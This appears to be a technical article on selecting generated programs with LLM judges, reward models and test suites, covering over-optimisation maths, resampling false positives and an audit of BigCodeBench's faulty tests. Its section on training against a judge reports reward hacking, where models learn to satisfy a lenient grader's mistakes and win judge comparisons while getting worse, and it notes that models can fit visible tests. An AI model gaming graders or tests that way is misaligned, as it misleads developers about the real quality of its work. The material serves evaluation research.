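### Weak selection and over-optimisation

A negative h doesn't by itself show over-optimisation, because a weak judge can also produce one. SFR-Judge 70B's picks from Qwen2.5-Coder's programs were worse than greedy but better than random, so choosing among ten samples still beat taking one. Over-optimisation is visible in how results change as the pool grows, and JETTS mostly can't detect it because it uses only one pool size. The exception is a judge that does worse than chance, since choosing from the pool then gives worse programs than taking one sample. Prometheus-2 7B's picks from Llama 3.1 8B's programs passed 26.2% of BigCodeBench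 tasks, against 28.0% for a random pick, and this judge also did worse than chance with at least four other generators.

Frick and colleagues varied the number of answers a reward model chooses from. For each prompt, their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has 32 answers from one of four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B. The prompts come from five benchmarks, among them IFEval and MBPP-Plus, a set of short Python tasks. For each K from 1 to 32, the researchers drew random sets of K answers, took the answer the reward model scored highest in each set, and averaged the true scores of those answers. If the curve of these averages peaks before K reaches 32, over-optimisation has started. On MBPP-Plus, the curves for many reward models turned down.

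Pairwise accuracy helps explain why. Frick and colleagues also gave each judge and reward model pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer from the same generator. Suppose that a share p of the generator's answers to a prompt are correct, and that the judge picks the correct answer from such a pair with probability a. With two samples, both are correct with probability p², and exactly one is correct with probability 2p(1 − p), so the pick is correct with probability

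p² + 2p(1 − p)a

which differs from the single-sample rate p by 2p(1 − p)(a − ½). The second sample therefore helps only if a is above one half. When half of the answers are correct, an accuracy of 0.64 adds 7 percentage points, and an accuracy of 0.44 takes away 3.

Nine of the fifteen judges and reward models that Frick and colleagues list scored 0.54 or less on MBPP-Plus, where guessing would give 0.50. Two scored below 0.50, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward at 0.49 and InternLM2-7B-Reward at 0.44. Claude 3.5, prompted as a judge, scored 0.86 on mathematics but only 0.54 on MBPP-Plus. A simple baseline that appears to favour the longer answer scored 0.31, which suggests that the correct program was usually the shorter one and that even a slight bias towards longer answers would put a reward model at a disadvantage.

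The IFEval results varied less, from 0.54 to 0.64, and none were below chance. InternLM2-7B-Reward was the best of the fifteen on IFEval but the worst on programs, so choosing answers well on one benchmark is poor evidence that a model will do so on another.

The earlier example of a judge with 96% pairwise accuracy showed that this measure can't predict the whole curve. These reward models date from 2024, so their individual scores are mainly of historical interest, but the curve is still the right test.

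### When approval rises and the pass rate doesn't

In a more recent experiment, reported in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou (2026), who was not part of the JETTS team, had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 problems from LiveCodeBench, another coding benchmark. The same model then judged whether each program was acceptable, without running it or seeing a reference solution. Hidden unit tests checked whether each program was actually correct.

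With one program per problem, the judge approved about 47% of the programs, while the true pass rate was 27%. With 16 to choose from, the judge's approval rate for the chosen programs rose to about 88%, but their true pass rate was only 29%. The gap between the two rates grew from 20 to 58.8 percentage points, so a developer who relied on the judge would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

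Some of that rise is close to automatic. A judge that accepts many wrong programs will nearly always find something to accept among 16. In general,

gap = (1 − p) × FP − p × FN

where p is the share of programs that are correct, FP is the share of wrong programs the judge accepts, and FN is the share of correct programs it rejects. When Zhou checked single programs, about 30% were correct, and the judge accepted 45% of the wrong ones and rejected 12% of the correct ones, which gives a gap of about 0.275. (This is higher than 0.20 because it leaves out verdicts that the scoring program couldn't read.) Selection then pushes FP towards 1 among the chosen programs, since the judge only passes over its approved programs when there are none.

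The formula also implies that the gap can never exceed 1 − p, so a judge can overstate the pass rate most on tasks that the generator usually fails. If the generator is right 27% of the time, its judge can overstate the pass rate by up to 73 percentage points, compared with at most 5 points if the generator is right 95% of the time.

The flat pass rate is harder to interpret than the gap, because the judge may have failed to choose correct programs or many pools may have contained none. Only the oracle's score at each pool size can distinguish these explanations, and one advantage of JETTS's measure is that it takes the oracle's score into account.

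Other judges gave very different results on the same 1,920 programs. Qwen3-8B had a gap of 0.378 with 16 programs. Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of +0.722 with a lenient prompt and −0.106 with a strict one. The negative gap means that it approved fewer picks than passed. Requiring several judges to agree helped, but only somewhat. In a related test, three judges, including one from a different model family, unanimously accepted 16% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times the rate expected if their mistakes were independent.

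Zhou's fix is to make the judge commit to its own solution before it assesses a program. The idea is that a judge that reads a plausible program first tends to follow its reasoning, including its mistakes. For Qwen3-8B, this cut the gap from 0.378 to 0.227. For Qwen3-1.7B, it made the gap slightly worse, from 0.588 to 0.637, because most of that model's own solutions were wrong. The fix therefore needs a judge that can solve the problem. A smaller gap means that the judge's approval is less inflated, but not necessarily that it picks better programs, because the gap could shrink just because the judge rejects more of them.

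### Why a judge can correlate well and still choose badly

Developers often check a judge by correlating its ratings with true scores over a large set of answers, which can be misleading. Suppose one task is easy, so nine of ten programs pass, and another is hard, so one of ten passes. A judge gives every program for the easy task 90 and every program for the hard task 30. Its ratings correlate at 0.8 with the test results, but it can't choose between two programs for the same task.

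Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 rated four answers from Llama models to each prompt on a scale of 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 over all answers, but at only 0.27 once Landesberg removed the differences between prompts. Choosing answers by these ratings achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. Most of the variation, 74% in the ratings and 81% in the reference scores, was between prompts, which does not help in choosing among answers to the same prompt.

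Ties made things worse, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different ratings and gave both answers the same one in 67% of pairs. When Landesberg had it compare two answers directly, ties fell from 60% to 4% on a matched set of pairs, and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. Some of those pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which inflates the recovery figures. When judges had to compare all four answers to a prompt in pairs under a controlled budget, they did worse than when they rated each answer separately. In JETTS, pairwise judging did better on most benchmarks. The advantage therefore seems to depend on the set-up, and a developer should test it on the pools of answers the judge will choose from.

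Recalibrating the ratings doesn't solve the problem if their order stays the same. Landesberg fitted a correction of this kind, which raised the overall correlation by about 23% but left recovery almost unchanged.

An easy test set can also make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the pools, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, though the judge was no better at the hard choices. JETTS shows a similar problem with RewardBench, a popular judge test that pairs answers from different generators. Skywork-Critic's 8B and 70B versions are only four points apart on RewardBench, but their average helpfulness in JETTS is 0.04 and 0.18. Answers from different generators often differ in style, so a judge can get many pairs right without working out which answer is correct.

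### Training against a judge

A developer can also train the generator on the judge's ratings, but the generator may then learn the judge's mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of criteria such as facts the answer should mention, and a language model acting as grader decided which criteria the answer met. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met. One set of runs used GPT-4o mini as the grader, and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed more often with a panel of three frontier models.

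With the weaker grader, the medical model's reward kept rising, but its score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark that physicians helped to write, peaked at 0.293 after 200 training steps. By step 450 the score had lost a quarter of its gain. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with simulated preferences. With the stronger grader, the HealthBench score was still improving at the last check, when it reached 0.316.

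Among the criteria that each model had newly learned to satisfy, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% over the medical run with the weaker grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes. For example, they gave credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, or for a claim that the answer implied but never made.

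Using a stronger grader didn't make the rubric a good measure of quality. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the model trained with the stronger grader to the original on 86% of medical prompts, but without them it preferred the original on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and very little penalised errors or padding. HealthBench's rubrics also favour inclusion, so its rising score under the stronger grader doesn't show whether the answers improved. Mahmoud's team ran each configuration only once, and these are not IFEval or BigCodeBench tasks, so the pattern matters more than the step at which the decline began.

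In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to seven billion parameters to produce answers that a judge preferred. With a small, weak judge, some models won over 90% of comparisons with their starting version but lost more than 10 points on general benchmarks. With stronger reward models, both the win rates and the benchmark losses were smaller.

Frick and colleagues trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a different reward model, then collected 12,190 votes from real users on the results. The best reward model raised its copy's rating from 1178 to 1216, but four of the nine produced copies no better than the original. The nine reward models had been chosen partly for their high RewardBench scores, and among them, a higher score tended to go with a worse result.

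### How far the results hold for stronger judges

JETTS's judges were all built on models from 2024 or earlier, and today's are much more capable. Landesberg's comparison of five judges on 500 of the Chatbot Arena prompts gives an idea of how much that matters:

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
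| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

GPT-5.2 chose far better than the other judges, so JETTS's finding that judges barely beat greedy decoding probably doesn't apply to the best current judges on ordinary chat requests. But these prompts have no checkable answer, and Landesberg acknowledges that the reference scores are only stand-ins for quality. GPT-5.2's lead could partly reflect shared preferences, as with AlpacaEval. A pilot with 24 prompts took all four answers to each prompt from one generator and used GPT-5.2's own ratings as the truth. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with those ratings over all answers, but its choices recovered only 2% of the possible improvement. The pilot had too few prompts for a reliable estimate, but its setup is the closest to ordinary best-of-N.

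On IFEval and BigCodeBench, a better judge makes fewer mistakes, but a better generator has a higher greedy score, which leaves less room for improvement. In JETTS, an oracle could add only 8.5 points to Qwen2.5 72B's greedy IFEval score. A better generator's remaining mistakes may also be subtler. JETTS's figures therefore don't show whether a current judge would help a current generator. To find out, a developer would have to measure it again, with the greedy answer as the baseline and more than one pool size.

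## Test suites choosing among programs

A judge decides whether a program is correct by reading it, while a test suite runs the program and checks the results. Tests therefore avoid some of the judges' typical mistakes, such as preferring a tidy program to a working one. But a suite covers only some of the possible inputs, so some wrong programs still pass, and the more programs a developer generates in search of one that passes, the more chances there are for a wrong one to pass.

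Here the tests are the proxy, so measuring true quality takes a fuller set of tests or a human reviewer.

### Keeping the first program that passes

In resampling, the generator writes a program and the developer runs the tests. If the program fails, the generator starts again from the same prompt, and the first program to pass becomes the output.

Suppose that a share p of the generator's programs for a task are correct and always pass, and that a share f of the wrong ones pass too. On each attempt, a correct program passes with probability p, a wrong program passes with probability (1 − p)f, and otherwise the program fails. A failure leaves the next attempt with exactly the same chances, so the accepted program is correct with probability

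p / (p + (1 − p)f)

whether it came from the first attempt or the thousandth. With f = 0.1, this ceiling is 81% if p = 0.3 and 34% if p = 0.05.

The measured pass rate has no such ceiling. The chance that at least one of N programs passes is

1 − [(1 − p)(1 − f)]^N

which approaches 100% as N grows. With p = 0.05 and f = 0.1, a single program passes 14.5% of the time and is correct 5% of the time. With 50 attempts, the developer almost always gets a passing program, and it is correct 34% of the time. Resampling has made the output nearly seven times as likely to be correct, which is a large gain, but the test results suggest a gain to 100%.

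Under these assumptions, extra attempts never make a correct output less likely, so true quality levels off but doesn't fall. In the earlier example with the pass/fail judge, it levelled off at 96% for the same reason. The judge accepted the 49% of programs that were correct and another 2% that were wrong, so 96% of the accepted programs were correct (0.49/0.51).

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed why resampling appeals to developers. It used SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems reported in open-source software, where each project's own unit tests check the fix. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system then solved 43%. Five attempts with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 also solved more problems than one with GPT-4o (29.6% against 24.0%), at less than a third of the cost. However, the paper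 counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed the tests. Because the same tests were used both to select fixes and to judge whether they were correct, these figures don't measure how many accepted fixes were wrong.

### Why the hardest tasks collect the false positives

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. Easy tasks usually get a passing program within one or two attempts, so later attempts go almost entirely to hard tasks. On hard tasks, correct programs are rare and a larger share of the programs that pass are wrong.

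Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, describe this with a simple model, using values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python functions. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy, and 87% of the programs written for them are correct. The other 42% are hard, and only 13% of the programs are correct. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. For 1,000 tasks, these values give:

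| Attempt | Tasks without a passing program so far | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 559 | 110 |
| 2 | 331 | 85 | 61 |
| 3 | 184 | 28 | 39 |
| 4 | 117 | 16 | 25 |

By the third attempt, 97% of the remaining tasks are hard, and the attempt adds more wrong programs than correct ones. In this model, the tests are equally strict on easy and hard tasks, so the rise in false positives comes entirely from the shortage of correct programs. If the attempts continue until every task has a passing program, 72% of the accepted programs are correct.

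Whether the developer should keep making attempts depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If it does as much harm as a correct program does good, the developer should stop after two attempts, even if computation is free. If it does ten times as much harm, even the first attempt isn't worth making, because the harm from 110 wrong programs would outweigh the good from 559 correct ones.

### Checking accepted programs with fuller tests

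Stroebl and colleagues also measured the ceiling directly. They accepted programs that passed the original HumanEval and MBPP tests, then checked those programs with HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests for the same tasks. They used the original tests as the proxy and treated the fuller suites as ground truth. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

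Models that were less accurate on a single attempt had a larger share of accepted programs that failed the fuller tests. This limits how far resampling can improve a weak model. If a strong model is right 90% of the time on its first attempt, and only 80% of a weaker model's accepted programs are right, the weaker model can't catch up no matter how many attempts it gets. Several models in the experiment couldn't catch up with GPT-4o for this reason.

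Most of the effect came from a large subset of tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, more than 10% of accepted programs were wrong.

One HumanEval task asks for the positive numbers in a list. A program that also rounded each number down to an integer passed, because the original tests contained only integers. Another program passed even though it dropped duplicates when sorting a list of number words. Some of the false positives are debatable. One program raised an error when given an empty list, where the fuller tests required it to return an empty list. Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge that the task descriptions are often vague about such cases.

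They then gave each correct output a value of 1, each wrong output a penalty, and no output a value of 0. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. At lower penalties, the best number varied a lot. False positives rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. They also had no evidence on what penalty is realistic, which depends on what the code is for, since a bug in a security system can do far more harm than one in a script that someone runs once.

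Wrong programs that passed the original tests (false positives) also followed style instructions less often than correct programs did. These instructions were to follow a naming convention, keep lines and functions short, or comment every line. This suggests that a developer who accepts a false positive gets code that is harder to read as well as wrong. Task difficulty may explain part of the gap, since false positives are more common on hard tasks, where there are more requirements to meet at once.

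These models date from 2024 or earlier, and HumanEval is easy for current models, so the optimum matters little now. The ceiling still applies to any generator whose tests accept wrong programs.

### Correct programs that fail, and tests that change their verdict

Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues took CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, and ran each problem's tests on the solutions that the dataset lists as correct. For 35 of the 122 problems with Python solutions, at least one of these solutions failed. Some problems allow several valid outputs but their tests accept only one, and some tests use inputs that the problem description rules out.

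Stroebl and colleagues consider this less serious than accepting wrong programs, because the generator can simply try again. But it also lowers the ceiling. If only a share t of correct programs pass, the accepted program is correct with probability

tp / (tp + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.3 and f = 0.1, rejecting half of the correct programs reduces the ceiling from 81% to 68%, because wrong programs get more chances to pass before a correct one does.

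In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had "flaky" tests, which can give different results for the same program. For example, two problems involved Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a program that didn't sort its output passed on some runs and failed on others. With 250 attempts, a lucky pass becomes likely. Brown's findings stayed much the same when the affected problems were removed. A developer can catch many lucky passes by running the tests on the accepted program several more times.

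### Stronger generators and fixed tests

More capable models write fewer wrong programs, but a fixed test suite accepts a larger share of the wrong programs they write. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed the HumanEval programs that Stroebl's team released. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small early chatbot model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the ranking by this rate almost matched the ranking by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.97. Iyengar found the same pattern on MBPP and CodeContests.

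Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl's result, but Iyengar measured f, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. Stroebl's team measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which also depends on how often the generator is right. If Vicuna-7B gets 10% of programs right and GPT-4o gets 87% right, Iyengar's values of f imply that about 12% of Vicuna's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with about 4% of GPT-4o's. The stronger model's accepted programs would still be more reliable, even though the tests miss a much larger share of its wrong programs.

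A likely reason is that a strong model's wrong programs are nearly right and fail only on unusual inputs, which small test suites tend to leave out. A value of f measured with one generator may be far too low for its successor, so the developer has to measure f again whenever the generator changes.

Reward models show a similar effect, but a developer can correct it by adjusting the acceptance threshold. On mathematics problems, 16 of 19 reward models with a fixed threshold accepted more wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B than from the 8B version. When Iyengar adjusted the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the 70B version. A pass/fail test suite has no threshold to adjust, so the developer has to write better tests.

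### Dividing computation between sampling and checking

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose which generators to use, how many programs to request and how much to spend on checking them. Iyengar's SPLIT method makes this choice using a pilot sample, typically 32 answers per task already marked correct or incorrect. It estimates how task difficulty varies, how often the checker accepts correct and wrong answers, and how often different generators fail on the same tasks. It then predicts the success rate of each possible plan and picks the plan with the highest rate.

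Iyengar tested SPLIT on CodeContests, using the example tests published with each problem as the proxy and all the problem's tests as the truth. On tasks outside the pilot, SPLIT's plans scored 0.62 percentage points below the best plan in hindsight. Always using the strongest model scored 0.94 points below the best plan, and the difference between this and SPLIT could be due to chance. Choosing the model with the best accuracy for its cost scored 3.74 points below. Planning therefore gained little over always using the strongest model on code, although it gained much more on some of the mathematics and question-answering tasks.

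Stopping at the first passing program is an easier way to reduce computation. A program chosen at random from later passing ones is no more likely to be correct than the first. On CodeContests, stopping early matched the success of the fixed plan with 5% to 25% less computation. Using the saved computation on tasks that still had no passing program added about half a percentage point. That gain calls for some caution because the earlier table suggests that passing programs are most likely to be wrong on those tasks, and Iyengar's measure doesn't penalise a wrong output more than a missing one.

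### Test suites that let few wrong programs through

Some test suites are much stricter than HumanEval's. Iyengar found that the published example tests for most CodeContests problems accepted none of the wrong programs, but those for a minority accepted many. A developer who used an average value of f would therefore be too suspicious of most accepted programs and too trusting of the rest.

The strongest counter-evidence comes from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming contest problems. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) had nine models repair programs that contained deliberately inserted bugs. The researchers submitted 216 repairs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests to the official judge of LeetCode, a programming practice site with its own hidden tests. The judge rejected 4 of them, or 1.85%. In a separate check, experienced programmers read 100 passing repairs and found no errors.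 With samples of this size, the true error rates could be as high as about 5% and 4%, respectively, but either would be much better than the results on HumanEval's weaker tasks.

This doesn't show that the same tests would be safe for resampling. A repair starts from a nearly correct program, which leaves less room for new mistakes. The four rejected repairs also changed more code unnecessarily than the accepted ones. For newly written programs, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* cites a figure of 6.5%.

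The models were also good at the task, with about 72% of their repairs passing across the whole benchmark, which also includes BigCodeBench tasks. If 1.85% of the passing repairs were wrong, the tests accepted roughly 4.5% of all the wrong repairs. With that value of f, the ceiling for a generator that is right only 5% of the time would be about 54%. This is a rough estimate, but it shows that a low error rate among a strong model's accepted programs doesn't guarantee a low one on tasks that the model usually fails.

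### How strong the tests need to be

The ceiling formula can be turned round to find how strict the tests must be. To keep the share of wrong programs among the accepted ones below e, f must be below

[e / (1 − e)] × [p / (1 − p)]

For e = 5%, the limits are:

| Share of the generator's programs that are correct | Largest acceptable f |
|---|---|
| 90% | 47% |
| 30% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 0.28% |
| 1% | 0.05% |

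Even poor tests are good enough when the generator is nearly always right. If it is right only one time in a hundred, the tests must let through no more than about one in 1,900 wrong programs. Resampling is most useful on tasks the generator rarely gets right, which are also the tasks that need the strictest tests.

Limiting the number of attempts, N, also helps. Iyengar proves that the success rate is at most N times the average f lower than it would be with tests that accept no wrong programs. With an average f of 0.1% and 20 attempts, the loss is at most two percentage points, whatever the mix of tasks.

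Code coverage can't replace a measurement of f, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests. BigCodeBench's tests run nearly every branch of the reference solutions, yet researchers have found weak tests among them. f can be measured directly by running the tests on programs from the same generator that are known to be wrong and counting how many pass. If none of n wrong programs pass, f is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so showing that f is below 0.28% takes about 1,100 wrong programs. The result holds only if the generator can't see the tests, since a model that can see them may write programs to fit them.

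### Tests written by a model

Outside benchmarks, developers rarely have a full test suite for a program that doesn't exist yet, and the obvious solution is to have a model write one. Stroebl and colleagues selected programs using only human-written tests and left model-written tests as an open question, though they expected them to add a risk of rejecting correct programs.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how many faults model-written tests catch. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote programs for tasks from HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench. The benchmarks' own tests served as the ground truth for which programs were wrong. The researchers discarded programs that crashed or failed more than half of those tests, and for each task kept the wrong program that failed the fewest. The models then wrote new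 tests, and a fault counted as detected if a test failed on the wrong program and passed on the reference solution.

Tests written from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% when the model had already written the faulty program in the same conversation. The tests usually ran more than 95% of the program's lines in both cases, so coverage doesn't explain the difference. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was given the code and then checked its own tests, it wrote nearly twice as many tests as it did from the description alone but caught fewer faults. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the expected results, because a test may run the faulty part of the program but treat the wrong answer as correct.

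If a developer used these tests to choose among programs and all the wrong ones were this hard to catch, f would be about 0.75. With p = 0.3, the accepted program would then be correct 36% of the time, barely better than picking at random. Actual results should be better, because the experiment left out the crude failures that are easy to catch. But a suite that detects a fault with one good test can also contain another test that wrongly rejects the reference solution. Results could then be worse, because a developer who requires every test to pass would lose correct programs too.

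The five models were mostly small or inexpensive, and a stronger model may write better tests. But at the detection rates measured here, model-written tests aren't strict enough for resampling on hard tasks. A developer who uses them anyway should have the model write them from the task description in a separate conversation, before it has seen any candidate program, because that setup caught the most faults with all five models.

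## Errors in BigCodeBench's tasks and tests

Many BigCodeBench tasks have tests that don't match their descriptions. On those tasks, the results mean little when a developer uses the tests to select programs or check a judge's choices. The benchmark's maintainers acknowledge flaky tests, missing random seeds and "overspecific test cases", and have asked users for corrections. An appendix to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes BigCodeBench+, which appears to be the largest attempt at a correction and covers all 1,140 tasks.

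### What the review found

The first pass flagged 646 tasks, or 57%, with these defects:

| Defect | Count |
|---|---|
| The description has two or more reasonable readings | 552 |
| A test crashes or demands something impossible | 358 |
| The tests accept trivial programs | 243 |
| The description contradicts itself or misstates the inputs or outputs | 72 |
| The description gives away the implementation | 6 |

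Many tasks have more than one defect, so the counts add up to 1,231. The appendix classes 927 of these defects as major, meaning they affect whether a program gets the right verdict. It doesn't give the number of tasks with a major defect, but if each type counts at most once per task, at least 303 tasks (27%) must have one.

After a second review of the 494 tasks that had seemed fair, BigCodeBench+ changed another 122, typically because their tests accepted trivial programs. It also excluded four tasks that were too ambiguous to fix with a small rewrite. In total, it changed 768 tasks and left 368 as they were.

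### How reliable the counts are

Language models did most of the reviewing. Two models first wrote programs for each task and argued about them. A third model, usually Gemini 2.5 Flash, then read the argument, the description, the tests and the reference solution, decided whether the task was fair, and proposed a repair. Two other models took the cases Gemini failed to process. The pipeline could settle a clear case automatically if the reviewing model reported a confidence of at least 0.85. The rest went to "manual and assisted" review, but the appendix doesn't give the number of tasks a person read.

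Before accepting a repair, the pipeline ran the new tests on the reference solution and rejected any test that the solution failed. A test that passed this check could still accept wrong programs or reject correct ones that differ from the reference.

There is less support for the decisions about which tasks were faulty. The pipeline's verdicts matched those of Claude Opus 4.5 on all five transcripts the researchers compared. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could be as low as 57%, and the researchers call the check informal. They also looked up ten of the most-discussed bug reports on the benchmark's public tracker. The pipeline had flagged nine of the ten tasks without seeing the reports. This suggests that it catches most well-known faults, but it doesn't measure false alarms, since a pipeline that flagged every task would have caught all ten.

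Other researchers have found some of the same problems. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) removed 26 BigCodeBench tasks because their reference solutions failed the supplied tests. That is only 2.3% of the benchmark, but identifying these faulty tasks requires no subjective judgement.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026), human annotators examined 200 BigCodeBench failures in which a program appeared to misuse a library. They traced 34.1% to unclear inputs or outputs in the description, 6.5% to errors in the tests, and 11.6% to tests that accept only one valid way of using a library. For example, a program can set a plot's title in more than one way, but the test checks only one place. The benchmark was therefore responsible for about half of these failures. The sample covers one kind of failure, mostly by older models, so the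 figure doesn't apply to failures in general.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports another audit, covering the half of BigCodeBench that uses only Python's standard library, but gives no figures because the audit failed a criterion set in advance. The share of faulty tasks therefore remains uncertain, and a human review of a random sample of the 646 would narrow it down. Newer versions of the benchmark may have fewer faults. The project's history, in ecosyste.ms' *bigcode-project/bigcodebench / commits*, includes a change to the simulated web responses in some tests and a move to version 0.1.4 of the dataset.

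### Two faulty tasks

Task 120 is to generate a series of random dates between a start date and an end date. According to the description, the series must have as many dates as there are days in the range, and both end dates are "inclusive". The range from 1 to 10 January therefore has ten days, but the test subtracts the start date from the end date and requires nine. Both models that attempted the task during the review returned ten dates and failed. A program that makes the common mistake of not counting the first day would pass.

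The repair changes only the description, which now defines the length as the end date minus the start date but still allows either date to appear in the series. This is an odd requirement, but the description now matches the test.

Task 939 involves removing special characters from file names. In one test, this turns three file names into "txt", and the expected output lists "txt" three times. A folder can't hold three files with the same name, so a program that adds something to each name to keep them distinct fails the test. A program could pass by renaming each file to "txt" in turn, overwriting the previous one, and then listing three names when only one file is left.

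The new test requires three different names, each containing "txt" and made up only of letters and digits. If the input files are the same, no program can pass both the old test and the new one. So unless the reviewers also replaced BigCodeBench's reference solution, either it failed the old test or this repair broke the pipeline's rule that the reference must pass.

### What faulty tests do when they select programs

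As before, let t be the share of correct programs that pass the tests and f the share of wrong programs that pass. Resampling can succeed more often than a random pick only if t is greater than f. Weak tests raise f, and over-specific tests lower t.

In task 120, the over-specific test reverses the two, because t is 0 and some wrong programs pass. Suppose the generator returns ten dates 80% of the time and nine dates 20% of the time, and that the developer uses an arbitrary program if none passes:

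| Attempts | Chance of a passing program | Chance that the chosen program follows the description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 5 | 67% | 33% |
| 10 | 89% | 11% |

The score rises because the developer is throwing away correct programs. True quality falls here, whereas it levelled off in the earlier examples with test suites.

Ambiguous descriptions are more common and do less damage. Task 664 involves drawing a sales chart with shading to show the standard deviation, but its description leaves unclear whether each product should have its own band. The tests require this. If a generator always writes a sound program but follows each reading half of the time, it passes 50% of the time with one attempt and 97% with five. If a tenth of a benchmark's tasks were like this, choosing among five programs would add 4.7 points to the overall score without making the programs any better.

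Training on such tasks teaches the model which interpretation the test's author prefers. Guessing what most people mean by a vague request is useful, but knowing that one author wanted separate bands doesn't help with another user's chart. Held-out tasks may not expose the problem if the same people wrote them with the same habits.

When tests are weak enough for a trivial program to pass, that program earns the same reward as a correct one, so training does not push the model towards the harder solution. Tests that no program can pass are the least harmful in training, since they never give a reward and they lower every model's score equally. For example, the tests in task 258 rely on an undefined constant, and according to the appendix every program fails them.

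These defects also matter when BigCodeBench's tests are used to score judges' choices between programs. In JETTS, a judge that picked a ten-date program for task 120 would lose credit, while the oracle would get credit for picking a nine-date one. The gap between the oracle and the greedy answer therefore includes some picks that no judge could make from the description, which makes judges look less helpful than they are. Weak tests make judges look more helpful by counting some bad picks as good, so the net effect is unclear.

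### Audits of other code benchmarks

BigCodeBench was built with more care than most code benchmarks. Cao, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 672 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025 and found that 46% had no quality check and 82.5% didn't consider coverage, which is how much of the code their tests run. Manual checking is becoming more common, with 193 new benchmarks using it in 2025, up from 84 the year before. BigCodeBench's main problem is tests that expect the wrong results, which its high coverage doesn't prevent.

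*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to audit 5,041 tasks from 24 coding benchmarks, not including BigCodeBench. The model found major defects in 14.1% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 14.2%. People checked 56 of its major findings, from 12 benchmarks, and judged 73% fully correct and 91% at least partly correct. The minimum of 27% for BigCodeBench is about twice the 14.1% found here, but the two audits define "major" differently, and some of BigCodeBench+'s findings may be false alarms.

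However, models don't always find more faults than people do. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit done mostly by models judged 27.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 tasks from real software projects, to be broken. Experienced engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 34.1% to be broken.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By the engineers' count, only 65.9% of the tasks are sound, so at least 14.4 points of the latest score must come from broken ones. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests check too little, so at least 5 points must come from tasks with other faults, such as tests that demand unstated details or descriptions that mislead. A model can pass those by following the project's conventions, remembering the original fix from its training data, or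 guessing, and we can't tell which from the score.

As models improve, faulty tasks also make up a growing share of the tasks they still fail. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and in 35.5% the tests enforced details that the description didn't mention. The rate for the whole benchmark would be lower, because the audit looked only at tasks o3 often failed, but a stronger model would have to make its gains on those tasks.

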